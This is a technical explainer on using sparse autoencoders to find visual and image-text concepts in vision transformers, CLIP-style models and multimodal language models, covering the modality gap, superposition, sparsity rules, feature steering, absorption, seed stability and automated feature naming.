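# Finding visual concepts, and concepts shared by images and text, with sparse decomposition

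## Image encoders, multimodal models and sparse autoencoders

Sparse decomposition is a family of methods for describing the internal activity of a neural network. At each step, a network holds its information in activation vectors, which are lists of hundreds or thousands of numbers. A single number in such a list rarely corresponds to anything a person could name. A sparse decomposition rewrites the vector as a weighted sum of a few directions from a large learned set, called the dictionary. When this works, each direction represents something recognisable, such as dogs or the colour red. The most common tool, the sparse autoencoder, became popular in research on language models. Researchers now also use it on networks that process images, alone or together with text.

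If a network that handles both images and text picks the right caption for a photograph of a dog, it must link the photograph to the word "dog" somewhere. It may have a single internal feature that responds to either, separate but related features for pictures of dogs and the word, or separate features that are connected only at the output. Telling these cases apart takes some knowledge of how the network turns pictures into vectors and how training relates those vectors to text.

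### How a picture becomes vectors

Most image encoders in this field are vision transformers. A transformer is a network that passes a sequence of vectors through a stack of layers. The first transformers processed text, with each vector representing a token (a word or part of one). *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) applied the same design to images with few changes.

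They cut the picture into square patches. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels, in patches of 16 by 16, gives 196 patches of 768 numbers each (16 × 16 pixels × 3 colour channels). A learned matrix $E$ turns each patch $x^i$ into a vector of the network's working width, and a learned position vector, added on top, records where the patch was. One extra vector, the class token, goes at the front. It has no patch behind it and starts out the same for every picture:

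$$z_0 = [x_{\text{class}};\; x^1E;\; x^2E;\; \dots;\; x^NE] + E_{\text{pos}}$$

In each layer, attention lets every vector take in information from every other, and a small network then transforms each vector separately. The layer adds both results to the existing vectors. After the last layer there are still $N$ patch vectors, plus the class token, which has gathered information from the whole image and serves as its summary vector. Some encoders produce this summary without a class token. SigLIP 2 (Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues, 2025), for example, combines the final patch vectors using learned attention weights.

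Because of attention, the vector for a patch of grass in a late layer can carry the information that a dog is standing on it. To decompose an image encoder, researchers therefore have to choose a layer and decide whether to use the summary vector or the patch vectors, which only loosely describe their own patches.

### Contrastive training and the modality gap

A vision transformer on its own has no connection to language. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) introduced CLIP, which learns this connection from 400 million images paired with text from the internet. CLIP is a joint embedding model. It has separate image and text encoders, with a learned linear map for each that takes its output into a shared space. Every embedding in that space has length 1, so the dot product of two embeddings is the cosine of the angle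 between them.

A batch of $N$ captioned pictures allows $N^2$ pairings, of which $N$ are right. Contrastive training raises the similarity of the right pairings and lowers that of the others. For image embedding $x_i$ with caption embedding $y_i$ the loss is

$$-\log \frac{\exp(x_i \cdot y_i/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} \exp(x_i \cdot y_j/\tau)}$$

and the full loss averages this with its mirror image, in which each caption has to find its picture. The temperature $\tau$ sets how much small differences count. In CLIP it ends at 0.01, where a lead of 0.05 in cosine makes one caption about 150 times as probable as another.

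Zhai, Mustafa and colleagues (2023), in *Sigmoid Loss for Language Image Pre-Training*, replaced the contest among captions with a separate yes-or-no decision for every pairing. Their model, SigLIP, minimises

$$-\log \sigma\big(s_{ij}\,(t\, x_i \cdot y_j + b)\big)$$

summed over all pairings, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, $s_{ij}$ is 1 for a right pairing and −1 for a wrong one, and $t$ and $b$ are a learned scale and offset.

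One might expect a picture and its caption to end up at nearly the same point. They do not. Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Mind the Gap*, ran 5,000 captioned photographs through CLIP and found the image embeddings in one region of the space and the text embeddings in another. They defined the modality gap as the difference between the two centres,

$$\Delta_{\text{gap}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} x_i - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} y_i ,$$

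and measured its length in CLIP at 0.82, on a sphere of radius 1.

Such a gap need not increase either loss. Adding the same amount to every similarity in the batch leaves the softmax fraction unchanged, and the offset $b$ can cancel it in the sigmoid loss. A picture's own caption can therefore be far from it, as long as the other captions are farther.

The cause of the gap is less settled. Liang and colleagues trace it to the encoders' random starting weights. An untrained encoder maps all its inputs into a narrow cone, which differs from one encoder to another, and contrastive training at low temperature then keeps the two cones apart. Different starting weights cannot be the only cause, because Mager, Nassar and Hansen (2026), in *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning*, found a gap between two encoders that started with identical weights and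 were both trained on pictures of handwritten digits. The centres of their outputs moved 0.75 apart at a temperature of 0.01, while at 0.09 the distance was 0.07. *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2025) lists other possible causes from the literature, including mismatched training pairs, too little training and an information bias in the data.

In a CLIP model that Mager and colleagues trained further on captioned photographs, a linear classifier could distinguish image embeddings from text embeddings with 99.98% accuracy. Raising the temperature to 0.7 closed the gap between them, but accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test of naming the object in a photograph, fell from 51.9% to 15.5%. When they instead swapped the image and text embeddings in 1% of each batch, so that some of the mismatched pairs paired two images, the gap shrank from 0.88 to 0.12 and ImageNet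 accuracy rose to 54.0%. A good joint space therefore doesn't require a wide gap, though the widely used models have one.

### Image tokens inside a language model

CLIP can rank captions but cannot write one. Multimodal language models can, and many of them reuse a contrastively trained image encoder as their front end. In LLaVA, which Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Visual Instruction Tuning*, the encoder is CLIP's. A projection matrix $W$ maps its patch vectors $Z_v$ to the width of the language model's word embeddings:

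$$H_v = W Z_v$$

The columns of $H_v$ are the image tokens. The language model processes them in the same input sequence as the embeddings of the words in the user's question.

Liu and colleagues trained LLaVA in two stages. They first adjusted only $W$ on 595,000 captioned pictures, keeping the encoder and the language model frozen. They then adjusted $W$ and the language model together on 158,000 examples of questions and answers about pictures. Both stages trained the model to predict the right text, so the image token for a patch showing part of a dog only has to be useful to the layers that follow. It doesn't have to lie near the embedding of the word "dog".

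Later designs keep the same outline. LLaVA-1.5 uses a small nonlinear network as its projector (*Inverse-LLaVA*, 2025), and Qwen 2.5 VL places the projected patch vectors in the context like the embedding of any other token (*A failure of Imagination*, 2026). Qwen3-VL departs further from the outline, as described in *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025). It merges each block of 2 by 2 patch vectors into one image token. It also takes features from three intermediate depths of the image encoder and adds them inside the first three layers of the language model, following a design called DeepStack.

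When image information enters a language model at several layers, it is not obvious which entry point the answer depends on. In *Interpreting DeepStack-Style Vision-Language Models*, Du, Nian and colleagues (2026) recoloured one object in a photograph from red to blue and fed the edited version through either the ordinary input or the deeper layers, but not both. In the original DeepStack model, 63% of answers about the object changed when the edit entered at the deeper layers, compared with 5% when it entered at the ordinary input. In the 8-billion and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3-VL, editing the ordinary input changed 65–74% of answers, and editing the deeper layers' input changed none. A dictionary fitted to the image tokens at the ordinary input would therefore cover the route behind most of the answers that changed in Qwen3-VL, but miss it in the original DeepStack model.

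### Neurons, directions and superposition

Looking for concepts in these vectors one coordinate, or neuron, at a time works only partly, because some neurons respond to a single recognisable thing but many do not. AISafety.info's *What are polysemantic neurons* describes one in a vision model that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, collects similar findings, including a small language model whose neurons responded to 3.6 identifiable patterns on average. It also reports that sparse combinations of such neurons can recover a concept cleanly, which suggests that a concept can be present even when no single neuron isolates it.

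The leading explanation is superposition. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained tiny networks to store five made-up features in two dimensions. When most features were present most of the time, the network stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. When features were rare, networks stored more features than they had dimensions, at overlapping angles. The overlap causes errors only when overlapping features occur together, which seldom happens when features are rare. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives two conditions for superposition, sparsity and a tolerance for some interference. High dimension also helps, because a space of 512 dimensions has room for only 512 directions at exact right angles but far more at nearly right angles. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) describes features as almost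 orthogonal directions of this kind.

From this comes the hypothesis behind all sparse decomposition, that concepts are directions. An activation vector $a$ is approximately

$$a \approx \sum_i z_i d_i$$

where $d_i$ is the direction for concept $i$, $z_i \ge 0$ is how strongly the concept is present, and nearly all the $z_i$ are zero.

The idea that networks represent each feature as one direction remains a hypothesis. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) argues that this idea can explain networks only partially, because they are nonlinear. Joseph, in *Bridging the VLM and mech interp communities for multimodal interpretability*, doubts that superposition is a good mental model. Some neurons mean different things at different activation strengths, and someone who looks only at the images with the highest activation could easily mistake this for superposition. If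 meaning can change with strength, a single number $z_i$ per direction misses part of that meaning.

### The sparse autoencoder

If concepts are directions, one still has to find them, and nobody has a list. A sparse autoencoder learns the directions from a large collection of activation vectors. It has an encoder, which computes a sparse code $z$ from the vector, and a decoder, which rebuilds the vector from the code:

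$$z = \Pi(Wa + b), \qquad \hat a = \sum_{i=1}^{c} z_i d_i$$

Here $W$ belongs to the autoencoder and is unrelated to LLaVA's projector. The number of directions $c$ is usually larger than the dimension of $a$. Training adjusts $W$, $b$ and the directions together to reduce the reconstruction loss $\lVert a - \hat a \rVert^2$. Versions of the method differ mainly in their sparsity rule, the function $\Pi$.

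The oldest common version uses ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero, and adds a penalty $\lambda \sum_i z_i$ to the loss that grows with total activation. The length of the directions must then be limited, because otherwise training could shrink the penalty by making the activations tiny and the directions very long. JumpReLU sets every value below a learned threshold to zero and leaves the rest unchanged. TopK keeps the $k$ largest values and sets all others to zero, so it needs no penalty. BatchTopK applies the same rule across a whole batch. With $k = 20$ and a batch of 1,000 vectors, it keeps the 20,000 largest values in the batch, so the number of features can vary between images, such as 40 for a crowded street scene and five for a blank wall.

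*Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-language Model Embedding Spaces* (Papadimitriou, Su and colleagues, 2025) compared autoencoders with different sparsity rules on the embeddings of four models, including CLIP and SigLIP. At equal sparsity, every autoencoder reconstructed the embeddings better than an older matrix-factorisation method, and BatchTopK did slightly better than the other rules.

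A small example shows what an encoder can get wrong. Three directions of length 1, $d_1$, $d_2$ and $d_3$, lie in a plane at 0, 60 and 120 degrees, and the input is the vector $a = 2d_1 + d_2$. The encoder takes the inner product of $a$ with each direction, and TopK keeps the two largest results.

| Direction | Inner product with $a$ | TopK code, $k = 2$ | True strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| $d_1$ (0°) | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2 |
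| $d_2$ (60°) | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1 |
| $d_3$ (120°) | −0.5 | 0 | 0 |

TopK picks the right two directions and overstates both. The inner product of $d_1$ and $d_2$ is 0.5, so each reading includes half of the other's strength: 2 + 0.5 for the first, 1 + 1 for the second. The squared error is 1.75, a quarter of the vector's squared length of 7. Once the two directions are known, solving

$$z_1 + 0.5\,z_2 = 2.5, \qquad 0.5\,z_1 + z_2 = 2.0$$

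recovers $z_1 = 2$ and $z_2 = 1$ exactly.

A trained encoder can do better than plain inner products because its rows need not equal the dictionary directions, but a single linear step cannot undo every overlap. In this plane $d_2 = d_1 + d_3$, so any row that has inner product 1 with $d_2$ and 0 with $d_1$ must also have inner product 1 with $d_3$. It will then indicate the 60-degree concept when only the 120-degree one is present. For the same reason, $a$ has a second exact code with two active features, $3d_1 + 1d_3$, and reconstruction alone cannot decide between the two codes. The ReLU penalty favors the first, whose strengths add up to 3 rather than 4. It also shrinks those strengths, from 2 and 1 to 1.9 and 0.9 when $\lambda = 0.3$. A sparse code is therefore one of several descriptions of a vector, and its features and their strengths depend partly on the rule used to choose it.

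A standard sparse autoencoder trained on a mix of images and captions treats a photograph and its caption as two unrelated vectors, because neither the loss nor the sparsity rules account for meaning or for which caption belongs to which image.

### Four senses of "shared"

If someone trains a dictionary on both images and text and reports that the two share the concept "dog", the claim can mean four different things.

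A concept can be shared by images and text in the sense that *one feature is active on both*. For example, a single dictionary entry may have a positive activation on photographs of dogs and on sentences about dogs. This can be checked by comparing the feature's activations on images and text. The modality score, the fraction of a feature's activation that comes from images, is one summary of that comparison. The content must also match, because a feature that is active on every input would look shared by this measure without representing a specific concept.

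Saying that images and text share a concept can mean that *two features have nearly the same direction*. One is active on photographs and the other on text, but the cosine between their dictionary directions is close to 1. This can be true even if no input activates both features.

A concept can also count as shared when *two features are active together on matching pairs*. When the image feature is active on a photograph, the text feature tends to be active on its caption, though their directions may be at right angles. This co-activation also depends on the data. In a collection full of dogs on walks, an image feature for dogs will be active together with a text feature for leads. Papadimitriou and colleagues multiply co-activation by similarity of direction in their bridge score, which is high only when the features are active together and point in similar directions.

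The last sense is that *the features have the same effect on the output*. Raising the activation of either the image feature or the text feature makes a multimodal language model more likely to write "dog", or moves a CLIP embedding towards the same captions. Only an intervention can establish this. Joseph gives the example of a feature in a small CLIP model that is active on pictures of pie. The feature may play no part in how the model recognises pie, and finding out requires changing its activation and checking whether the classification changes.

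## Extracting visual concepts from an image encoder

An image encoder is an easier subject for sparse decomposition than a multimodal model, because all its inputs are pictures and anyone can look at the ones that activate a feature. Researchers were finding visual concepts in such encoders before they had sparse autoencoders. Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, show that the older methods and the newer one solve the same problem. Stack the activation vectors of many pictures as the rows of a matrix $A$, then look for a dictionary $D$, with one direction per row, and a matrix of codes $Z$ that minimise the squared error

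$$\lVert A - ZD \rVert_F^2 .$$

The methods differ in the constraints they put on $Z$ and $D$. K-means clustering gives each vector exactly one concept. Principal component analysis requires directions at right angles, so it cannot find more concepts than the vectors have dimensions. Non-negative matrix factorisation, a common choice for convolutional networks, allows no negative numbers in either matrix, so concepts can add up but cannot cancel each other. A sparse autoencoder computes $Z$ with its encoder, which can process the data in batches. This let Fel and colleagues use about 250 million patch vectors per pass from DINOv2, an encoder trained on images without captions. A TopK autoencoder explained 90% of the variance in DINOv2's activations, compared with 67% for a relaxed form of matrix factorisation.

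*The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (Gorton, 2024) applied sparse autoencoders to InceptionV1, an old convolutional network whose neurons other researchers had catalogued individually. The catalogue included neurons that detect curves at particular orientations, but some orientations had no neuron. Gorton showed the network synthetic curves at many orientations and found autoencoder features that detected several of the missing ones. One catalogued neuron had responded to curves in two very different orientations. The autoencoder split it mainly into three features, one for each orientation and a third that still responded to both. When Gorton raised the sparsity penalty, the third feature weakened and the other two strengthened, which suggests that the third was an error of the autoencoder rather than a concept in the network. Gorton offers these results as examples, without a systematic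 count.

In the same year Hugo Fry trained one of the first sparse autoencoders on CLIP, using the class token of a large image encoder and pictures from ImageNet. On average 26 features were active per picture, and some features represented quite abstract things, such as animals eating other animals. Although 118 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes are dogs, the dog features mixed many breeds. CLIP can distinguish breeds, however. *Sparse autoencoders reveal selective remapping of visual concepts during adaptation* (Lim, Choi and colleagues, 2024) reports that a smaller CLIP model reached 85% and 95% accuracy on two halves of a set of cat and dog breeds. Fry's encoder therefore probably contained the breed information too, but his autoencoder had not isolated it.

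### From activations to inspected features

Lim and colleagues' autoencoder, PatchSAE, is a good example of the whole procedure. They took activations from a CLIP encoder with 16-pixel patches, after the eleventh of its twelve layers. The autoencoder's input is every patch vector plus the class token, and its dictionary has 49,152 directions, 64 times the width of a vector. They trained it on ImageNet with the ReLU rule and weighted every token equally in the loss.

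Before looking at any feature, one can replace the encoder's activations with the dictionary's reconstructions to check how much the dictionary has missed. When Lim and colleagues did this with CLIP, its ImageNet accuracy fell from 68.25% to 64.82%, so the sparse code is missing some of the information the encoder uses to recognize objects.

The next step is to find out what each feature stands for. Lim and colleagues score every picture by how active the feature is over its patches and keep the highest-scoring pictures as reference images. They also compute how often the feature is active, how strongly, and how widely its activation spreads over ImageNet's classes. For the last of these they use the label entropy, a measure they take from Fry. If $p_c$ is the share of the feature's activation that comes from class $c$, the entropy is

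$$H = -\sum_c p_c \log p_c .$$

A feature that is active on only one breed of dog has an entropy of 0, and one that divides its activation evenly among four breeds has an entropy of $\log 4 \approx 1.39$. A high-entropy feature may be noise, or it may represent something many classes share, such as a drawing style. In PatchSAE, features that were rarely and weakly active tended to have no recognisable content, and those that were frequently and strongly active were easier to interpret.

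Because PatchSAE decomposes every patch, it can also show where in the picture a feature is active. In two photographs of hens with different backgrounds, one feature was active on the hen in both, while others were active in only one, on a net or on something yellow. Another feature was active where the word "milk" appeared, so a feature in an image encoder can depend on written text even though the encoder takes only images as input.

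Reference images show only the top of a feature's activation range. A feature that looks like "hen" at its strongest may be active on many different things at half that strength. Gorton therefore divided each feature's range into ten equal intervals and sampled images from each.

### Layers, patches and the summary vector

The layer affects how general the concepts are. Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, trained an autoencoder on the class token at each of 40 layers of a large DINOv2 model. ImageNet's classes belong to a tree of categories, so for each feature they found the smallest category that contains all the classes it is active on. They then calculated the fraction of that category's classes that the feature covers. They found almost nothing in early layers. At layer 24, most features were active either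 on a single class or on many unrelated ones. Ninety features at layer 36 covered every class in some larger category, such as whales, warships or woodwind instruments.

Over all layers, 479 features, only about one in a thousand, covered more than 99% of a category. Six directions did so in an equally large random set, and none of the encoder's own neurons did. But the tree is a strict standard, since a good feature for stripes or snow would fail it.

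The choice of tokens also matters. In *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders at every layer of a CLIP encoder and counted the active features per token. Patch vectors had 300 to 700, with more at the centre of the picture than at the edges. The class token had few in the early layers and many more from about the sixth or seventh. The usual count for the language model GPT-2 was 20 to 50. Joseph and colleagues take this difference as a sign that vision and language models process information in fundamentally different ways.

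That conclusion is stronger than the counts support. The GPT-2 figures come from autoencoders that other people trained, and the number of active features depends heavily on the sparsity rule. Ro, Choi and Kim (2026), in *Beyond Semantics*, set BatchTopK to 30 active features per patch on another CLIP encoder and still explained about 90% of the variance. A comparison between vision and language would need to hold reconstruction quality fixed.

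Ro and colleagues studied how much of the image each patch feature depends on. A feature labelled "dog" might respond to a piece of fur or to the whole animal, and it is often impossible to tell which from reference images. Vision transformers also have a few outlier tokens, which are patch vectors of unusual length that tend to appear in plain background areas and carry information about the entire image. When a feature is active on such a token, we learn little about the patch at that position.

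To separate the two kinds of feature, they enlarge a picture by one row and one column of patches and cut two crops from it, shifted by a single patch. Most patches then appear in both crops with identical pixels, but with different positions and slightly different surroundings. For each feature $j$ they take the five pictures that activate it most and compare its activation maps $M_1$ and $M_2$ on the shared patches:

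$$\text{CDS}_j = \frac{1}{5\,D} \sum_{m=1}^{5} \text{EMD}\big(M_{1}^{(m)}, M_{2}^{(m)}\big)$$

The earth mover's distance (EMD) is the average distance that activation must move over the grid to turn one map into the other, and $D$ is the grid's diagonal. With 14 by 14 patches, the shared grid is 13 by 13 and its diagonal is 18.4 patches. A feature whose activation stays on the same fur scores near 0, while one whose activation all moves five patches scores 0.27. Ro and colleagues set the threshold for this encoder at 0.14, or about two and a half patches. Of the 24,576 features, 17,329 scored below the threshold and count as local, and the other 7,247 count as image-wide.

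They then subtracted each group from the patch vectors and trained simple classifiers on what remained.

| Patch vectors (CLIP, 16-pixel patches) | ImageNet accuracy, % | Segmentation score (higher is better) | Depth error (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 74.82 | 25.87 | 0.884 |
| Image-wide features removed | 75.54 | 26.02 | 0.862 |
| Local features removed | 64.86 | 11.65 | 0.948 |

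Performance on segmentation, which assigns every pixel to an object or surface, fell most when the local features were removed. The local group was more than twice as large as the image-wide group, which may explain part of the drop. In a larger CLIP encoder with higher resolution, removing the local features raised ImageNet accuracy from 80.69% to 82.89%, but segmentation performance still dropped sharply. The split between local and image-wide features also appeared in DINOv2, SigLIP 2 and DeiT3, which was trained on class labels.

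A PatchSAE-style map of a local feature shows where something is, but the map of an image-wide feature may change completely after a shift of one patch. Image-wide features were also harder to name because their top pictures often had less in common.

### Whether the encoder uses the features

Reference images cannot show whether the encoder uses a feature, as with Joseph's pie example. To test this, Joseph and colleagues steered the encoder by setting one feature to a high activation on all patches, and compared CLIP's probabilities over a 5,000-word vocabulary before and after. Their steerability score is based on the squared changes in probability. If steering moves all the probability evenly onto $n$ words, each word contributes $(1/n)^2$ and the score is $1/n$. A feature that moves all the probability to "dragon" for every picture scores 1, and one that spreads it evenly over ten words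 scores 0.1.

In a sample of 12,000 features from layer 11, 1,322 scored above 0.1 and about 100 scored close to 1. The proportion was similar for the encoder's own neurons, but the dictionary is 64 times larger. Steering a quarter of the neurons gave access to about 50 of the 5,000 words, while steering a quarter of the features gave access to about 550. The features that scored lower, 89% of the sample, may still be useful. They may work only in combination, or represent something that no word in the vocabulary describes.

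Switching features off produced more modest results. CLIP is worse at telling men from women in some groups of the CelebA photographs because it relies on blond hair as a cue. After Joseph and colleagues removed the features most associated with blond hair, accuracy in the worst group rose from 77.8% to 81.1%. On Waterbirds, where the background misleads the model about the type of bird, worst-group accuracy rose only from 22.4% to 24.6%. The method did better against typographic attacks, in which someone writes a word such as "tiger" on a picture of something else. Switching off 495 features, 1% of the dictionary, raised accuracy on three sets of attacked pictures from 66% to 72%, from 63% to 67%, and from 54% to 79%. Accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures fell by 0.7 points.

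Features can also help explain what changes when someone adapts a model to a new task. Lim and colleagues studied MaPLe, a method that leaves CLIP's weights unchanged and trains a few extra input vectors for each encoder. Because the weights stay the same, they could apply one dictionary before and after adaptation and compare the most active features for each class. On a set of flower species, accuracy rose from 56% to 88%, but the top features barely changed. About 10.8 features per class were highly active both before and after, and 0.01 per class became highly active. Adaptation seems to have connected existing concepts to the right class names. The exception was EuroSAT, a set of satellite images, where 6.9 features per class stayed highly active and 4.1 became highly active.

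This design favours finding that the adapted model reuses existing concepts, because a dictionary fitted to the original CLIP can describe the adapted model only with the directions already in the dictionary. A new concept would show up as reconstruction error. Lim and colleagues partly address this bias by repeating their experiments with an autoencoder trained on the adapted model, and they conclude that the original dictionary transfers well. Their result covers only adaptation with extra input vectors, and retraining the weights could have a different effect.

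Olson and colleagues trained an autoencoder on the text encoder of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, and steered the generated pictures by strengthening single features while the encoder processed a prompt. A multimodal language model then named the difference in the pictures, with labels such as "elderly" or "neon". Steering lowered the measured similarity between picture and prompt from 0.264 to 0.216, so the pictures lost some of what the user had asked for. Adding the label to the prompt raised its similarity to the steered picture to 0.228, a small but consistent increase. In Stable Diffusion 3.5, which combines three text encoders, many features had no recognisable meaning and steering was much harder.

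### Coarse and fine concepts

A dictionary has a fixed number of entries, and the loss doesn't determine how specific they should be. Given more entries, an autoencoder may replace one feature for dogs with several for different breeds. This is called feature splitting, and it isn't always a defect. Gorton found a neuron for boundaries with fur on one side, which the autoencoder separated into a general boundary feature and one specific to fur. But splitting makes the number of features an unreliable count of concepts, and removing one dog feature may leave several others in place.

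Absorption is harder to notice. Suppose the encoder represents every dog by a unit vector $p$ and adds a perpendicular unit vector $c$ if the dog is a poodle. A poodle is then $p + c$. A dictionary containing $p$ and $c$ needs two active features for a poodle, with strengths that add up to 2. A dictionary containing $p$ and the combined direction $(p+c)/\sqrt{2}$ needs only one, with strength 1.41. Both dictionaries reconstruct every dog perfectly, but the sparsity penalty favours the second. In the second dictionary, the dog feature does not activate on poodles, and a person who looks only at the reference images would not notice.

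*Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reproduces this in a toy model with 20 artificial features, some of them parents of others. In a standard autoencoder, the parent features did not activate when their children did. The proposed remedy is a nested dictionary, named after Russian dolls. Training samples several lengths $m$ and requires the first $m$ features to reconstruct the input on their own:

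$$\sum_{m} \Big\lVert a - \sum_{i \le m} z_i d_i \Big\rVert^2 + \text{sparsity penalty}$$

If the dog feature comes early in the list and the poodle feature late, the short versions of the dictionary can represent a poodle only as a dog. Their squared error on a poodle is 1 when the dog feature is active and 2 when it is inactive. General concepts therefore tend to come early in the list and stay active for their special cases.

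*Interpreting CLIP with Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoders* (Zaigrajew, Baniecki and Biecek, 2025) uses the same name for a different kind of nesting. Its autoencoder reconstructs each CLIP embedding from the single strongest feature, then from the strongest two, four, eight and so on, and adds up the errors. The coarse features are whichever are strongest for a given picture, and no part of the dictionary is reserved for general concepts, so this version protects less against absorption.

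It reconstructs well. On ImageNet, a version that puts more weight on the sparse levels left 0.7% of the variance unexplained, compared with 1.1% for a TopK autoencoder with 256 active features and 17% for one with 64. Only four of its features never activated on the training data, compared with 296 for the TopK autoencoder with 256 active features. However, about 17% of its 6,144 features are active on a typical picture, which is over 1,000 and too many to read as a description. In practice one would look at only the strongest few.

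### Training again with another seed

A more basic objection is that the features may reflect one training run and not the encoder, since a different random seed can produce a different dictionary. Fel and colleagues measured this by matching the directions of two dictionaries as closely as possible and averaging the cosine similarity of the pairs. For TopK autoencoders on DINOv2, the average was 0.54. They suggest, as a first approximation, that half the concepts survive retraining and the other half are new. The average alone can't show that, because it would be the same if every pair had a cosine similarity of 0.54.

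Their remedy is the archetypal autoencoder, which ties the directions to real data. They first reduce all the activation vectors to 32,000 cluster centres $C$, then require the dictionary to have the form

$$D = WC + \Lambda ,$$

where every row of $W$ consists of non-negative weights that sum to 1. Each direction is thus a weighted average of typical activations, plus a small correction $\Lambda$ whose size has a fixed limit. Agreement between runs rose to 0.93, at almost no cost in reconstruction (89.3% of variance explained, compared with 89.5%).

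Part of that stability may come from the initialisation. The published pseudocode starts each direction at a cluster centre, so two runs with the same centres also share a starting point. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, cites work by Brzozowski and Chung that attributes the stability of archetypal autoencoders to their initialisation and to the metric used to measure it.

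Two of Fel and colleagues' other tests do not depend on agreement between runs. In one, they made collages of four objects each and checked whether every kind of object had its own feature. With DINOv2, accuracy was 81% for TopK and 94% for the archetypal version with the correction. In the other, they compared the dictionary with the directions that a network's classifier uses for its classes. For a ResNet, the average best match rose from 0.31 to 0.62. Archetypal dictionaries therefore seem to have advantages besides stability, even if the figure of 0.93 overstates how stable they are.

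Similar directions don't guarantee similar behaviour either, since two features can point the same way and be active on different patches. Li removed a feature from DINOv2 or SigLIP, separately removed its best match from another run's dictionary, and compared the resulting changes $\delta$ and $\delta'$ in the encoder's output:

$$\epsilon = \frac{\sum \lVert \delta' - \delta \rVert^2}{\sum \lVert \delta \rVert^2}$$

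A pair passes if $\epsilon$ is at most 0.25. Between 12% and 70% of pairs passed, depending on the encoder, layer and dictionary size. None passed when the matches were randomly shuffled.

The threshold is strict. At the layer of the edit, the same error equals $1 + r^2 - 2rc\rho$, where $c$ is the cosine of the two directions, $\rho$ the cosine of their activations over all patches and $r$ the ratio of their overall strengths. Two equally strong features with $c = 0.96$ and $\rho = 0.9$ would have an error of 0.27 and narrowly miss the threshold. Li also trained on only 4,000 pictures per setting, and larger training sets might give more stable features. Even so, a result that rests on one feature from one run needs checking in a second run.

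The best reply to the objection that features vary with the random seed comes from work on language models. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders on the same layer of GPT-2 and counted how often each feature reappeared, treating two features as a match if their cosine similarity was at least 0.7. Many features reappeared in nearly every run, a smaller group in almost none, and few fell in between. The unstable features were active less than half as often as the stable ones, and their descriptions mostly concerned word fragments or punctuation. Removing unstable features did little harm to the reconstruction or to GPT-2's predictions, even when the researchers removed four times as many of them as they did of the stable features.

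The unstable features changed individually from run to run, but together they spanned nearly the same region of the activation space each time, so they were not pure noise. If a concept occupies a plane instead of a single line, any two axes in the plane describe it equally well, and each run may produce a different pair. Gorton's curve detectors are a plausible visual example, because orientation varies continuously and has no natural dividing points. It is not yet clear whether unstable features matter as little in image encoders, although Papadimitriou and colleagues found that the most heavily used features of SigLIP's joint space do recur between runs.

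### Comparison with simple probes

A linear probe is a classifier trained directly on activation vectors with labelled examples. It takes little compute to train, so if it finds a concept as well as a dictionary does, the dictionary may not be worth the effort. Olson and colleagues compared the two approaches directly by training one linear classifier on an encoder's summary vectors and another on the sparse codes of the same vectors. They trained both on ordinary ImageNet pictures and tested them on images that included new photographs, pencil sketches, photographs chosen for their difficulty, and artistic renditions.

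| Accuracy, % | ImageNet | New photographs | Sketches | Difficult photographs | Artistic renditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, original vectors | 83.23 | 75.00 | 62.18 | 58.19 | 75.15 |
| DINOv2, sparse codes | 83.84 | 75.46 | 63.38 | 61.83 | 66.31 |
| CLIP, original vectors | 79.67 | 70.16 | 53.50 | 42.07 | 57.54 |
| CLIP, sparse codes | 81.85 | 72.54 | 53.83 | 39.56 | 55.77 |
| ResNet, original vectors | 80.14 | 68.61 | 28.75 | 5.00 | 27.34 |
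| ResNet, sparse codes | 78.28 | 66.38 | 25.37 | 2.61 | 23.21 |

The sparse codes outperformed the original vectors in only seven of the 15 comparisons, although Olson and colleagues describe the result as a success. Most of the gains were small, and the largest difference in the table is a loss of almost nine points for DINOv2 on artistic renditions. They also say that more tuning might improve the classifiers on the original vectors. Sparsity itself does seem to have some effect, because an autoencoder of the same kind without the sparsity penalty performed about as well as the original vectors.

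If accuracy is all that matters, then, there is little reason to use a dictionary for a concept that someone can already name and label. But a probe can find only what its labels describe. The features that Fel and colleagues found in DINOv2 with a dictionary included one for the shadows of dogs and another that was active on barbers but not on their customers, and few people would have thought to collect labels for either.

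## Naming the features and testing whether each has one meaning

A trained dictionary is a numbered list of directions without names. Fel and colleagues had to look at pictures to tell that one DINOv2 feature represented the shadows of dogs. With tens of thousands of features, researchers need a faster way to name them. They also need to test whether each feature has a single meaning, because the name "dog" is misleading if the feature is just as active on rulers.

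### Describing the images that activate a feature

Researchers usually name a feature after what its top images have in common, but many names can fit the same images. For example, sixteen photographs of white poodles on grass fit "poodle", "dog", "white fur" and "lawn" equally well.

A model can write the description instead, and a second step can test it. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) divided each image into a 4 by 4 grid and had LLaVA-1.5 caption every cell. The language model Gemma then read the captions for five of a feature's top images, along with the feature's activation in each cell, and proposed a concept. Next, Gemma received that concept and the captions of ten other images, five that strongly activate the feature and five random ones, and predicted the activation in each cell. The feature's score is the correlation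 between predicted and true activations. A description that is too broad scores badly because it leads Gemma to predict activation on random images too.

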